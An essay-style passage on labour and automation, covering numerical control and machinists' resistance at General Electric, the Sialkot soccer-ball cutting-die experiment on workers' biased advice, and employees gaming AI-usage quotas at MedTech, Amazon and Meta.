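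In numerical control, a programmer in an office worked from the drawing to calculate every position, speed and feed (the rate at which the tool advances through the metal) and put them on tape as coded numbers. This made it possible to cut shapes no machinist could produce by hand. But the programmer had to foresee everything that would happen at the machine, and somebody had to test the finished tape on it. Noble compared numerical control to the Jacquard loom, whose makers worked out each pattern on graph paper and punched it into cards. He compared record-playback to the later player pianos, which reproduced a pianist's actual performance.

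General Electric stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, when it accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment. Noble attributes the choice partly to the US Air Force, which wanted complicated aircraft parts, sponsored the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and created a market for the machines. He adds that many engineers were attracted to the idea of a fully automatic factory.

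Noble's most disputed reason is that managers wanted control of the shop floor. General Electric had lost a bitter strike in 1946, and its workers in Schenectady kept walking out over speed and pay. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at the company, recalled that record-playback would have left the machinist in charge of speeds, the number of cuts and output. His colleague John Dutcher had designed an automatic grinding machine for Bethlehem Steel, which complained that its operators were holding output to a set number of finished rolls a day. Dutcher said record-playback could not have solved that problem.

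A machinist who knew the company was recording him could have worked slowly, as Roy's workmates did before a new job had a price. Engineers could have removed the pauses and sped up the tape, but they would still have copied his choice of cuts. General Electric never found out whether machinists would slow down, because its engineers made all the recordings themselves and did not tell the union about the project.

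Record-playback would not necessarily have been better for machinists as a group. Its promoters wanted to use the tapes of a few excellent machinists to run many machines with lower-paid operators. Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist for General Electric, drew on the project for *Player Piano*, his novel about a society in which automation has left most people without useful work. Noble thought unions might have kept programming work for their members, since every new part would have needed a new recording, but he acknowledged that this was speculation.

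### Overrides, corrections and bad tapes

Many managers tried to use numerical control in the way Braverman described. Noble cites a 1969 study by Earl Lundgren of seven shops in the American Midwest, where the managers all intended to move as much planning as possible into the office. Some companies paid operators of the new machines less. A skilled machinist at Boeing who had moved to a numerically controlled machine complained that "my brain wasn't needed any more".

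Numerically controlled machines needed more attention than managers had expected. Metal castings varied, tools wore down, electronics failed and programmers made mistakes. John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill at a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania, described his work to a union newspaper in 1967. One tape had 80 positions but skipped from the 39th to the 41st. The programmer would have needed about two hours to correct it, so Glavin put in the missing step himself. Another time, a programming error moved the table while a two-inch drill was seven inches inside the metal. The machine threw the drill fifty feet down the shop, knocking off a helper's hat.

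After that, Glavin made sure he understood the tapes, although the company said operators did not need to read them. Others learned to edit them. A man who installed punch presses once watched an operator correct a tape by making new holes with a hand punch and filling the wrong ones with scraps of paper from the rubbish.

Most operators also had an override, a dial that let them run the machine more slowly than the program specified. They needed it to deal with rough castings and worn tools, but they could also use it to restrict output. At TRW's plant in Cleveland, supervisors noticed that the overrides on the lathes were set to 80 per cent on every shift. Managers then programmed the machines at 120 per cent of the intended rate, so that they would run at 96 per cent if the operators left the dials at 80. At Brown and Sharpe, a machine-tool maker, operators set the dials to 70 per cent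 and managers programmed the machines at 130 per cent, which gave 91 per cent of the intended rate.

Other companies tried to take control of the override dial away from operators. Hamilton Standard, an aircraft-parts manufacturer, fitted switches that disconnected the dial without the operator's knowledge. At General Electric's aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, operators used a screwdriver to reset the face of the dial so that it read 100 per cent when the machine was running slower than that. Managers there considered locking the overrides but did not. Locking them would have stopped operators from slowing the machines, but it would also have stopped them from correcting errors.

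An operator could also do harm by doing nothing, such as letting a tape run when he saw that it was about to ruin a part or damage the machine. Some operators at Lynn said that if the company treated them like button-pushers, they would work that way. They stopped making small repairs and sometimes did not prevent a crash. Managers called this sabotage, though an operator who let a bad tape run had only followed the program.

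### General Electric's experiment at Lynn

The company caused some of this trouble by putting operators of tape-controlled lathes two pay grades below men who did much the same work on conventional lathes. It did so because it believed the new machines needed less skill. Early in 1965 the whole plant went on strike for 28 days, and the operators won the higher grade.

Production was still poor. Managers measured performance by "tape time", the share of time a machine ran under tape control, and wanted it to reach 80 per cent. Operators learned to fool the time-study men by running slow rough-cutting programs on finishing work, which could stretch a twenty-minute job to an hour and a half. An operator who stopped the tape to protect the quality of a part lowered his machine's tape time.

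In 1968 General Electric began a Pilot Program that gave 21 operators on seven lathes more control over their work. They had no foreman, chose their own lunch breaks and received a 10 per cent bonus. In return they corrected tapes, inspected parts and did some maintenance, and from June 1970 they also scheduled their own work. In 1971 the company extended the programme to about sixty people and raised the original members' bonus to 16 per cent. A General Motors executive who visited in 1972 reported less scrap and no grievances.

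General Electric nevertheless refused to expand the programme further. It brought back the foremen in 1974 and announced the end of the experiment in 1975. Noble concluded that managers had sacrificed profitable production to keep their power.

It is unclear from the figures whether the programme saved money. Its manager calculated a net saving of $190,000 in 1970, while another manager later put the cost at $800,000 a year. In 1972 the company said it had found no improvement in machine use and no significant fall in labour costs. However, it was still relying on tape time and had no sound figures from before the programme for comparison, and many of the parts had changed. Managers also had a financial reason to stop the programme, because workers elsewhere in the company might demand the same bonus. They told the union that they could not manage this type of operation, so control clearly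 mattered to them, but it is harder to show that they gave up profit for it.

The operators received a temporary bonus for knowledge that General Electric could use permanently, which matters for anyone asked to share what she knows. A union negotiator complained in 1971 that the company was picking the operators' brains. When the company phased out the bonus, it declined to say which of the extra duties would end with it. One former member thought the company had learned how to get the most out of the machines and kept all the gains.

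### Objections to the deskilling argument

Noble's book had what the Society for the History of Technology calls a "distinctly polarized reception". One dispute concerned how typical his factories were. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books* with James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, B. Kuttner argued that numerical control was mostly a tool for job shops, small firms that make parts to order, and that it raised the skill of people there. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Michigan, accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting metal, but said that they had fewer than 10 per cent of installations. Fallows admired the book's history of the machines but found its claim about deskilling much less persuasive.

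Kuttner was an employer and may have seen the change more favourably than his machinists did. But Noble drew heavily on large plants, and even some of these moved away from strict deskilling. TRW and Boeing raised their operators' grade and pay after discovering how much the machines depended on them. At Lynn, the first programmers had little or no experience of machining, and the company later promoted machinists to the job. This returned programming to people who understood the work, but did not necessarily make the operator's own job more skilled.

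Workers sometimes kept control of a machine when they could program it on the shop floor. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, found that operators in shops using record-playback or other manual methods kept both this control and their previous pay scale. Pay for work on numerical control varied. When the union at Lynn asked how other plants had handled it, the union's researcher found no consistent pattern and concluded that the result depended on each local union's power and negotiating skill.

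Another dispute concerns why numerical control won out over record-playback. Record-playback had real technical faults. Its motors introduced small errors during both recording and playback, and it could copy only what a person could already do. An aircraft manufacturer that needed very complicated parts had good reason to reject it. General Electric's version was also unfinished and contained about two hundred electronic tubes, which put off many possible buyers. Holmes and his colleagues believed they could have fixed many of the faults with more money, but they never had the chance to prove it.

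British experience suggests that military demand mattered a great deal. Hamilton (1997), in a University of Warwick thesis, describes four British projects of the mid-1950s to develop automatic controllers for machine tools. The companies abandoned all four when the expected market failed to appear. If managers' desire for control had been enough to sell numerical control, these projects should have done better. American developers had the Air Force as a customer, which could explain much of their success without any plan to weaken labour. But General Electric's engineers remembered managerial control as one of the attractions, so it probably played some part.

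Braverman's critics also said that he paid too little attention to workers' resistance and to the new skills that technology can create, and that Taylor's methods were only a passing stage in management. The sociologist John Bellamy Foster lists these criticisms in an introduction to a later edition of Braverman's book. The overrides and edited tapes are good evidence for the criticism about resistance, since management never gained the full control that Braverman's third step describes.

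Planners also did not always have the knowledge that the argument attributes to them. In *More News from Nowhere*, Peterson (1986) describes his work as a machinist in Hamilton, Ontario, from 1977. One of his jobs was to mill fishplates, flat pieces of steel that support rails. The planning department allowed four minutes for each plate, but the operators knew that they could do it in a third of the time. The planners eventually replaced the vice, which held one plate, with a magnetic table that held three, and cut the allowance to 1.35 minutes, apparently by dividing the old time by three. But loading, filing and painting each plate took as long as before. If those tasks had taken one of the original four minutes, the new allowance should have been two minutes.

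Peterson also saw machinists withhold their knowledge from a fellow worker. Men on a numerically controlled machine refused to train a woman whom the company had assigned to it. They said that the union would not allow it, that women did not belong in machine shops, and that the company wanted to replace men with low-paid women. Their reasons combined fear of cheaper labour with a wish to keep women out, and the woman lost her chance to learn.

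A narrower version of the deskilling argument holds despite these objections. Employers do sometimes choose or use technology to depend less on skilled workers, and managers in Noble's study said so openly. But numerical control did not lower skill everywhere. Its effects depended on the kind of firm, the workers' bargaining power and who wrote the programs. Even the managers who tried hardest to take decisions away from operators still needed them to notice when something was going wrong.

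### Tapes and AI agents

AI agents can gather workers' knowledge too. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* extends Braverman's argument to AI, and Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, compare the recording of machinists' movements with AI trained to copy an individual worker. When the employee uses an agent for her weekly report, her instructions and corrections also record which figures she trusts, what she leaves out and how she deals with missing data. If the agent's logs keep them, her employer may be able to reuse them.

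An agent also differs from a tape-controlled lathe in who writes its instructions. At Lynn, operators usually received their programs from an office. An employee who uses an agent can write its instructions herself, in ordinary language, and change them at any time. She decides how to do the report and leaves much of the execution to the agent, which makes her more like Braverman's planner than his machine operator. She may also be able to run an agent on a private account, whereas the machinists had to use the company's lathes.

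This gives her more power than the operators had, but it may not last. Once the employer has a working copy of her instructions, a less experienced colleague may be able to take over the report. Whether she keeps that power depends largely on who controls the account and its records, and on how much of her judgement she has written down.

The employer will still need somebody to catch the agent's mistakes, but the employee may have less reason to do so than Glavin, who could be injured by a bad tape. A wrong figure in the employee's report may harm only the people who rely on it. As with the operators' overrides, an employee who often stops the agent may be checking it carefully or making the job last longer, and a log of the interruptions would look much the same in either case. A manager who treats every interruption as wasted time would repeat the mistake of tape time and give the employee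 a reason to let errors through.

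## A better cutting tool that soccer-ball workers resisted

Machinists had obvious reasons to distrust numerical control, which could take over much of their skill. In 2012 a team of economists brought a simpler tool to the soccer-ball factories of Sialkot, Pakistan, a metal cutter that wasted less material. It threatened nobody's job, but workers resisted it too. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) traced much of the resistance to how the factories paid their workers. They tested this explanation by paying some workers to show their employers what the tool could do.

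### The new die

Sialkot has about 135 soccer-ball producers, which make some 30 million balls a year. The standard ball is made of 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. A worker cuts these from sheets of artificial leather, called rexine, with a die that works like a pastry cutter. He places the die by hand, brings a hydraulic press down on it with a foot pedal, slides the sheet along and starts again. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so he wastes only about 8 per cent of the sheet. Pentagons leave gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 per cent with the usual die, which cut two pentagons joined along a full edge.

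The economists first paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but the consultant found none. Then Eric Verhoogen, a member of the team, noticed an unfamiliar cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. He and an architect, Annalisa Guzzini, designed a die in which neighbouring pentagons share only half an edge. They later learned that mathematicians had already identified the pattern as the densest known packing of regular pentagons. The die raised the yield of a sheet from about 250 pentagons to at least 272.

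At the median firm, the new die lowered the rexine cost of each pentagon by 6.76 per cent. Pentagons account for about a third of a ball's rexine cost, and rexine, with its cloth backing and glue, accounts for about 45 per cent of the ball's total cost. The material saving is therefore 0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45, or about 1 per cent of the cost of a ball.

Slower cutting would offset little of this, because cutters' wages were less than half a per cent of total cost. Even if pentagons took twice as long to cut and the firm paid for all the extra time, its costs would rise by only 0.15 per cent. Atkin and colleagues put the median firm's net saving at 0.82 per cent, or about $413 a month, in an industry with profit margins of around 8 per cent. A firm that received the die free would typically recover its other costs, such as new printing screens, in 22 days.

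### Five adopters in fifteen months

In May 2012 the team randomly chose 35 firms to receive the die, a blueprint and a 30-minute demonstration. It gave another 18 firms $300, the value of the die, and gave 79 firms nothing. The team originally planned to study how the die spread from the first group to the others. At each demonstration the firm's own cutter practised until he got 272 pentagons from a sheet, and no cutter needed more than three sheets.

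The team counted a firm as an adopter once it had made more than 1,000 balls with the die. By August 2013, only five of the 35 firms had done so. One of the 79 firms that received nothing, among the largest in the city, had also adopted the die. It had bought 32 of them, which is hard to explain unless they save money.

When the team asked 18 of the non-adopters why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. Four blamed problems with printing, although a new screen design cost only about $6. Pay may help explain the large buyer's purchase. More than 90 per cent of firms paid cutters a piece rate, typically about 1.5 rupees a ball, but this one paid a monthly salary with a performance bonus.

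Under a piece rate, a cutter who works more slowly earns less, while the owner keeps the value of the saved rexine. The cutter's loss was probably small. In tests that Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2016) list in the article's online appendix, ten cutters took between 2 minutes 25 seconds and 3 minutes 3 seconds to cut a sheet with the new die, against a typical 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. But each sheet yielded more pentagons, so the time per pentagon rose by only about 15 per cent. If pentagons take a third of the cutting time, that would lower a cutter's hourly earnings by about 5 per cent. The cutters did not know this beforehand, however, and one who feared that pentagons would take twice as long would have expected to lose a quarter of his pay.

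Some cutters told their employers that the die hardly helped. One owner said his firm was getting only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. The team timed his cutter, who produced 279 from one sheet and said privately that he could get ten or twelve extra. When the owner came in and asked him the same thing, he answered "only 2 to 4 extra panels". He was then asked to cut a sheet while the owner watched, by which time he stood to earn a bonus for a good performance, and he produced 275. The firm later adopted the die.

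Sialkot's cutters had accepted a new tool before. In 1994 firms began replacing a die that cut one pentagon at a time with the two-pentagon die, which was much faster and apparently wasted no more material. Of 24 owners asked about the change, 23 remembered no resistance from cutters, and all 14 who could recall the timing said they had adopted the new die within six months.

### Why owners listen to a biased adviser

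Owners presumably know that a cutter cares about his own pay, so it is puzzling that they take his advice. Atkin and colleagues explain this with a model in which an informed worker advises an uninformed owner. The worker produces *se* units, where *s* is the speed of the tool and *e* is his effort, and earns a piece rate β on each. Effort costs him *e*²/2. He does best by choosing *e* = βs, which leaves him with a benefit of

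β²*s*²/2.

This expression does not include the cost of material, so at a fixed piece rate the worker prefers a faster tool to a slower one, however much rexine the slower one saves.

The owner sets the piece rate before a new tool arrives. The worker then learns what kind of tool it is and gives his advice, and the owner decides whether to adopt it. The owner sees the effect on costs only afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that the possibilities look like this:

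| New tool | Chance | Owner's gain from adopting | Worker's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, saves nothing | 70% | −$100 | Reject |
| Slower, saves material | 10% | $300 | Reject |
| Faster, saves no material | 20% | $150 | Adopt |

An owner who adopted every new tool would lose $10 on average. One who follows the worker's advice adopts only the faster tools and gains $30 on average. The owner therefore does better by listening, even knowing that the worker will sometimes advise against a good tool. When the worker advises against a tool, the odds are seven to one that it is useless. Completely honest advice would be worth $60, or $30 more, because the owner would also adopt the material-saving tools that the worker advises against.

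The owner can recover some of that $30 by promising a higher piece rate if a new tool lowers material costs. The worker will recommend such a tool as long as the new rate times the new speed exceeds the old rate times the old speed. If the tool is 10 per cent slower, the rate has to rise by a little over 11 per cent. Worker and owner then want the same tools, so the worker has no reason to lie.

Such a promise may not be worth making. In the example, an owner who had to spend more than $30 to set up the new terms, or to make workers believe them, would do better to keep the old piece rate and miss the occasional good tool.

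The model covers a single encounter, so it leaves out the chance that an owner will later discover bad advice and punish the worker for it. Atkin and colleagues reply that a worker can also make honest mistakes about how much material a tool saves, so an owner who later learns that the tool was good can't be sure the worker lied.

### A bonus for showing that the die worked

In September 2013 the team began a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still making balls. It reminded all of them about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 firms, chosen at random, the team also explained to the owner why workers might be resisting. It then offered a cutter $150 and a printer $120, about a month's earnings for each, if they could show the owner within a month that they had mastered the new die. The other 16 firms were the comparison group. The cutter's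 target was 272 pentagons from one sheet in three minutes, though the team allowed a small margin that it did not announce. The workers received a third of the money at once and the rest when they passed.

Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. In the bonus group, eight accepted the offer and five then adopted the die within six months. None of the thirteen comparison firms adopted it in that time, though one did later. Atkin and colleagues estimated that the offer raised the probability of adoption by 32 percentage points in the first six months and by 27 points after about a year.

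One cutter turned down the bonus. He told the team that the owner would not compensate him for the extra panels, so the bonus was "not worth all the tensions in future". His decision depends a good deal on how much he expected to lose. The bonus, a month's pay, would cover a 5 per cent cut in earnings for 20 months, but a 25 per cent cut for only four.

Five firms is a small number to base a conclusion on. If those five had been going to adopt anyway, a simple random split of the 26 non-adopters would have put all of them in the bonus group about once in fifty tries. Atkin and colleagues tested this more fully by checking all 25,872,000 ways their procedure could have assigned the firms, and none would have produced a larger effect in the first six months. The later result is weaker, because on a stricter measure of adoption about 12 per cent of the possible assignments would have given a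 more extreme result.

Covering the cost of change may explain some of the payments' effect, but it does not seem to explain all of it. The payments totalled $320 a firm, including $50 for overheads, which is less than the median firm stood to save in a month. In simulations where owners thought the die had an even chance of working as described, a subsidy of that size raised adoption by only 1 percentage point. When owners gave it a 1 per cent chance, adoption rose by 24 points, compared with 32 in the experiment.

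It is harder to say which part of the offer mattered most, because the bonus came with an explanation of the workers' motives, free material to practise on and a timed test in front of the owner. A reminder was not enough in the comparison group, but no group received the explanation or the test without the money. Hearing why his cutter might mislead him could have made an owner more sceptical of the cutter's advice, even without the bonus.

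### Why owners had not changed the pay

Owners could have offered a similar bonus themselves. One said that his cutter took 15 minutes longer to cut 25 sheets with the new die, and that he paid the cutter 100 rupees more for the day, about a dollar, which he said was "not a big deal". But 21 of 22 owners said they had not discussed with their head cutter whether the die should change his pay.

When the team asked 18 owners why they had offered no incentive, six said that workers would then expect incentives for other tasks. Three thought other workers would find it unfair, and three had not thought of offering one. Of 14 head cutters, 11 said it was not their place to make suggestions about pay. Only one said that a suggestion would make the firm more likely to adopt the die and that his income would then fall, which is the reason the model would predict.

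Piece rates in Sialkot also rarely changed. Ten of 24 firms left their head cutter's pay unchanged for 13 months while prices rose by 8.4 per cent. Most used round figures such as 1, 1.5 or 2 rupees a ball. For a cutter on 1.5 rupees, the next round figure was a third higher, far more than he needed to make up for a slightly slower die.

Leaving rates alone helps prevent the ratchet effect, but it is a problem when a good tool is slower and the rate should go up. Atkin and colleagues think most owners knew they could change the terms but saw little point, because they did not expect tools like the new die to come along often.

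### AI pilots and a share of the gains

A manager who pilots an AI agent often depends on the people using it to judge whether it works. Suppose the manager gives an agent to the employee who writes the weekly report and asks her about it a month later. If it saves her five hours and she can keep them, she has good reason to recommend it, as with the two-pentagon die of 1994. If recommending it would mean more work, or hours of unpaid checking while another department gets the benefit, she is in much the same position as the cutters.

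An employee may also rate an agent too highly. Since the worker in the model ignores the cost of material, he would recommend a faster tool even if it wasted rexine. Similarly, an employee could praise an agent that finishes her report quickly but leaves errors for somebody else to find. A manager who hears only from her could keep a bad agent or reject a good one.

Pay tied to output can discourage workers from using new tools, but it can also encourage them to use AI. *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants used a language model significantly more under performance pay or a tournament than when they received a lump sum. This is consistent with Sialkot, where piece-rate workers had welcomed a die that made them faster. But a laboratory task leaves out much of what an employee might fear about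 adopting AI at work, such as a higher target next year.

Two field trials should give more direct evidence. *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, a trial registered by researchers from Harvard Business School, LMU Munich and the engineering company Siemens, addresses nearly the same problem as the soccer-ball study. Engineers bear the burden of learning an AI tool, while the organisation gets the long-term benefit. The trial is due to run until the end of 2027. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, which began in July 2026, employees of a large consulting firm can train agents on their own knowledge, and a randomly chosen half receive credit for the agents they create, including recognition and visibility. Recognition costs an employer little, but it may not be enough to motivate employees who think they are training their replacements.

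Atkin and colleagues concluded that employees probably need to expect a share of the gains for a new technology to succeed, and that the employer's promise of a share has to be credible. Their experiment avoided the credibility problem because outsiders paid the bonus, a third of it in advance.

One way to share gains is through a company-wide pool. *Startup's employees warmed to AI after the launch of a profit-sharing program*, on the news site Briefly, gives a startup's own account of such a scheme. The company puts profit above a threshold into the pool and divides it among eligible employees in proportion to salary. The account has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the scheme changed anyone's mind about AI. Like the Hawthorne wiremen's pool, the scheme also splits each gain among many people. In a firm of 50 people on equal salaries, an employee who reveals a saving worth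 $1,000 to the pool gets $20 of it and may lose all her free hours. The Sialkot bonus, by contrast, went to the particular people whose co-operation the owner needed.

That bonus also paid for a demonstration with results the owner could count, rather than for a favourable opinion. An agent's work is harder to judge in three minutes. If an employee earns a bonus for showing that the agent can write the report, she has reason to pick a week when the report is easy, so the manager would need to choose the test cases and check the figures independently.

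The payment would probably also have to be larger than it was in Sialkot. The new die required slightly more labour from the cutters, and a firm could compensate them fully with a small part of its savings. An employee could lose her job to an agent that does most of her work, and a month's pay is poor compensation for that. A guarantee of continued employment would address her fear of losing the job more directly, if she believed it.

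The timing of the offer could also matter. Atkin and colleagues suspected that some cutters were reluctant to show the die working because they had already told the owner it was no good. An employee who has spent a month calling an agent useless would also be embarrassed to show that it works, so a manager who plans to reward her for an honest answer should offer the reward before the pilot starts.

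## Quotas for AI use at a medical-device company, Amazon and Meta

The economists in Sialkot paid workers to show that a new tool worked. Many employers have promoted AI more bluntly, by counting how much each employee uses it and pressuring those who use it too little. This can get people to try a tool, but it also encourages usage gaming, producing AI activity to satisfy a usage measure rather than to get work done.

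The best evidence comes from a Chinese medical-device company, called MedTech Corp in *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Gong, Hou and colleagues had the text and time of every query that employees sent to the company's AI assistant, so they could check what the queries were for. Amazon and Meta became better known for usage gaming in spring 2026, but the evidence about them is mostly company statements, leaked memos and anonymous accounts.

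### A quota of 200 queries a month

MedTech employs about 9,000 people in 46 branches. On 1 March 2025 it gave everyone outside production an assistant built on DeepSeek's language models and trained further on the company's documents. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60 minutes by hand. By the end of the month only 14.8 per cent of these employees had sent it a query.

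On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of the roughly 5,000 employees to send the assistant at least 200 queries each a month. Anyone who fell short once would get a formal warning, and repeat offenders would be fined 200 renminbi, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose to 46 per cent by the end of April and 59.1 per cent by the end of June.

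Most of them did no more than the company required. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent sent 220 or fewer. Economists call clustering at a threshold "bunching". If people had sent queries only when their work called for it, 200 would have been no more common than 199 or 201. The assistant displayed a running count for the month, so employees could easily stop at 200. Roy's piecework earnings had bunched in much the same way just above $1.25 an hour, but the machine operators were keeping below a ceiling they had set themselves, while MedTech's employees were trying to reach a minimum set by management.

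The 95 per cent includes people who fell short of 200, so it does not show how many landed close to it. In the average branch, about a third of employees came within 20 queries of the target in at least one month.

Many employees also waited until late in the month to meet their quota. Each workday early in the month accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for each of the last few workdays.

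A rough calculation shows why an employee might pad her total. Suppose her work gives her 60 useful things to ask in a month, 140 short of the required 200. If she works 160 hours a month, a fine of 2 per cent equals her pay for 3.2 hours. At one minute each, 140 filler queries would take her 2 hours and 20 minutes, which is less time than she would work to earn the amount of the fine. At two minutes each, they would take 4 hours and 40 minutes, and she would do better to pay the fine. A colleague with 250 useful questions has no need to pad. The rule therefore produces many totals of exactly 200, from people who can pad quickly, and leaves others well below or above that number.

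### Sorting useful queries from padding

Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had sent earlier in the month. They then used a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to sort every query into one of three groups: clearly work-related, generic or weakly work-related, and personal or off-task. They gave the model the query and the employee's position, branch and department, but not the date, the target in force or any measure of the employee's performance, so these could not influence the sorting.

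To check the model, three people independently sorted 1,000 randomly chosen queries. The model's agreement with the majority of them was 0.815 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were between neighbouring groups.

Under the 200-query target, 31 per cent of queries were repeated or off-task. Employees asked for a groom's speech and a fourth-grade logic puzzle, and one query asked whether cooking fish in an air fryer would destroy its omega-3.

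The true share of padding could be higher or lower than 31 per cent. It could be higher because employees can pad their usage with simple questions about medical devices, which look like real work. The model was also told to accept even a single word as clearly work-related if it plainly belonged to the employee's daily work, and a repeated question with one word changed did not count as a repeat. On the other hand, an employee may repeat a question because the first answer was poor, or might have asked for help with a wedding speech even without a quota. Gong and colleagues point out that repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline and became less common when the target fell, which would be surprising if employees were mainly trying to get better answers.

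### Halving the target

Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at what employees were asking.

Headquarters announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted it differently. Nineteen applied the new target in July, and eight more between August and December. Fifteen were still enforcing the old one at the end of the year. The researchers could therefore compare employees who had a target of 100 with others in the same company who had a target of 200 in the same month.

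Suppose, for illustration, that average use falls from 110 queries to 80 in a branch that switches in July, and from 90 to 88 in a branch that does not. The second branch suggests that use would have fallen by 2 anyway, so the estimated effect of the lower target is a fall of 28. Gong and colleagues applied this method, called difference-in-differences, to 42 branches and about 44,000 monthly records of individual employees, using the equation

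*Y* = *a* + *m* + β*L* + *e*.

Here *Y* is the number of queries an employee sends in a month, *a* is her own usual level and *m* covers anything that affects the whole company that month. *L* is 1 if her branch has switched to the lower target and 0 otherwise, and *e* is what remains unexplained. The estimate of β measures the effect of the lower target.

| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect | 95 per cent confidence interval |
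|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales employees only) | +7% | +1% to +14% |

Use fell by 30 per cent of its average level, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall. The average fell by much less than 100 because many employees had sent few queries or none. Most of the extra queries that the higher target produced were padding, so total use became a worse guide to useful work under that target.

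Employees still aimed at the target. The spike moved to 100 queries, the exact number that 11 per cent of users now sent. But a quarter of users sent more than 110, whereas only 5 per cent had sent more than 220 under the old target. Employees also wrote clearer queries, and the number of queries that scored 10 out of 10 for relevance to the person's job rose by 11.5 a month.

The average combines two groups that responded differently to the lower target. Employees who had never come within 20 queries of the old target sent 13 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month and 14 more work-related ones, so their total barely changed. Those who had come that close sent 39 fewer repeated or off-task queries, but also 20 fewer work-related ones. Some of those 20 were probably padding that looked like work. Others may have been useful, in which case the lower target did some harm that the average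 doesn't show.

### How far to trust the results

The comparison would be misleading if the branches that switched would have followed a different trend even without switching. Before the change, branches that later switched averaged 88 queries per employee a month, and 51 per cent of employees in them were active users. The figures for branches that never switched were 67 queries and 39 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the characteristics that Gong and colleagues tested did not predict when a branch would switch. But with only 42 branches, such tests can easily miss a real difference.

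The method compares each employee with her own usual level, so a difference in trend would bias the estimate but a steady difference in use would not. The researchers found no sign of a difference in trend before the switch, but the branches that switched in July had spent only three months under the old target. When they allowed each branch its own trend, the fall in work-related queries grew from 2.7 to 8.7 and came close to statistical significance. Repeated or off-task queries then accounted for about 73 per cent of the total fall instead of 90 per cent.

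The main result held in several other checks. Standard difference-in-differences can give misleading estimates when groups switch at different times, because it partly uses early switchers as a comparison for later ones. A method that avoids this gave a fall of 31 queries and an 8 per cent rise in sales. When the switching dates were randomly reshuffled among branches 1,000 times, the real dates produced much larger effects than almost all of the random ones.

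The sales result is less certain. It covers a little over 500 salespeople in eight branches, although leaving out any one branch made little difference. It is also surprisingly large. Gong and colleagues found that each additional repeated or off-task query was associated with about 0.025 per cent lower sales. After the change, the salespeople sent 28 fewer of these queries per month, which would raise sales by about 0.7 per cent, a tenth of the estimated effect. The lower target may have helped in other ways, such as by ending a month-end rush to send queries when salespeople could have been closing deals. It is unclear from the data whether it did, and the true effect may be nearer the bottom of the range.

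### Tokenmaxxing at Amazon

Technology companies have often measured AI use in tokens, the units of text that AI models process and suppliers bill for. Employees who run up their token counts to look good are said to be "tokenmaxxing".

Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, employees told the *Financial Times* in May that some staff were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents, to carry out unnecessary tasks. A MeshClaw agent can sort email, use the messaging service Slack and start code releases, so even an unnecessary task may affect a working system.

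The company told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews. Employees doubted it, and one said, "Managers are looking at it." According to 404 Media, another employee cheated on a leaderboard after managers said the employee was not using AI enough. Mediaweek reports that this criticism came in a performance review. If so, the employee had good reason to think that the count mattered, despite the official policy.

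Amazon closed the leaderboard, called KiroRank, in May. In its announcement, the company said KiroRank had achieved its aim of encouraging AI use, though several employees suspected that cheating and cost were the real reasons. A spokesperson said that a group of employees had built it and had never meant it to promote use for its own sake. But senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). The company also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code.

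Amazon still counts how much its engineers use AI. In a memo to engineers published in October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called measures such as token use "deeply flawed" but wrote that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". The memo gave no figures to support this. A correlation could also arise because keen engineers both use more AI and get more done, in which case making everyone else use more would achieve little. At MedTech, the total number of queries a salesperson sent had no significant relation to sales. That total combined work-related queries, which were associated with higher sales, and repeated or off-task queries, which were associated with lower sales.

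### Claudeonomics at Meta

Meta told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. One employee then used company data to build a leaderboard of token use called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 people, listed the 250 heaviest users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some people left agents running for hours to raise their token counts.

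Employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The top user reached 281 billion, around 400 times the average. That user wasn't necessarily wasting tokens, since an engineer could be running many agents on a large project. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him calling this "easy money."

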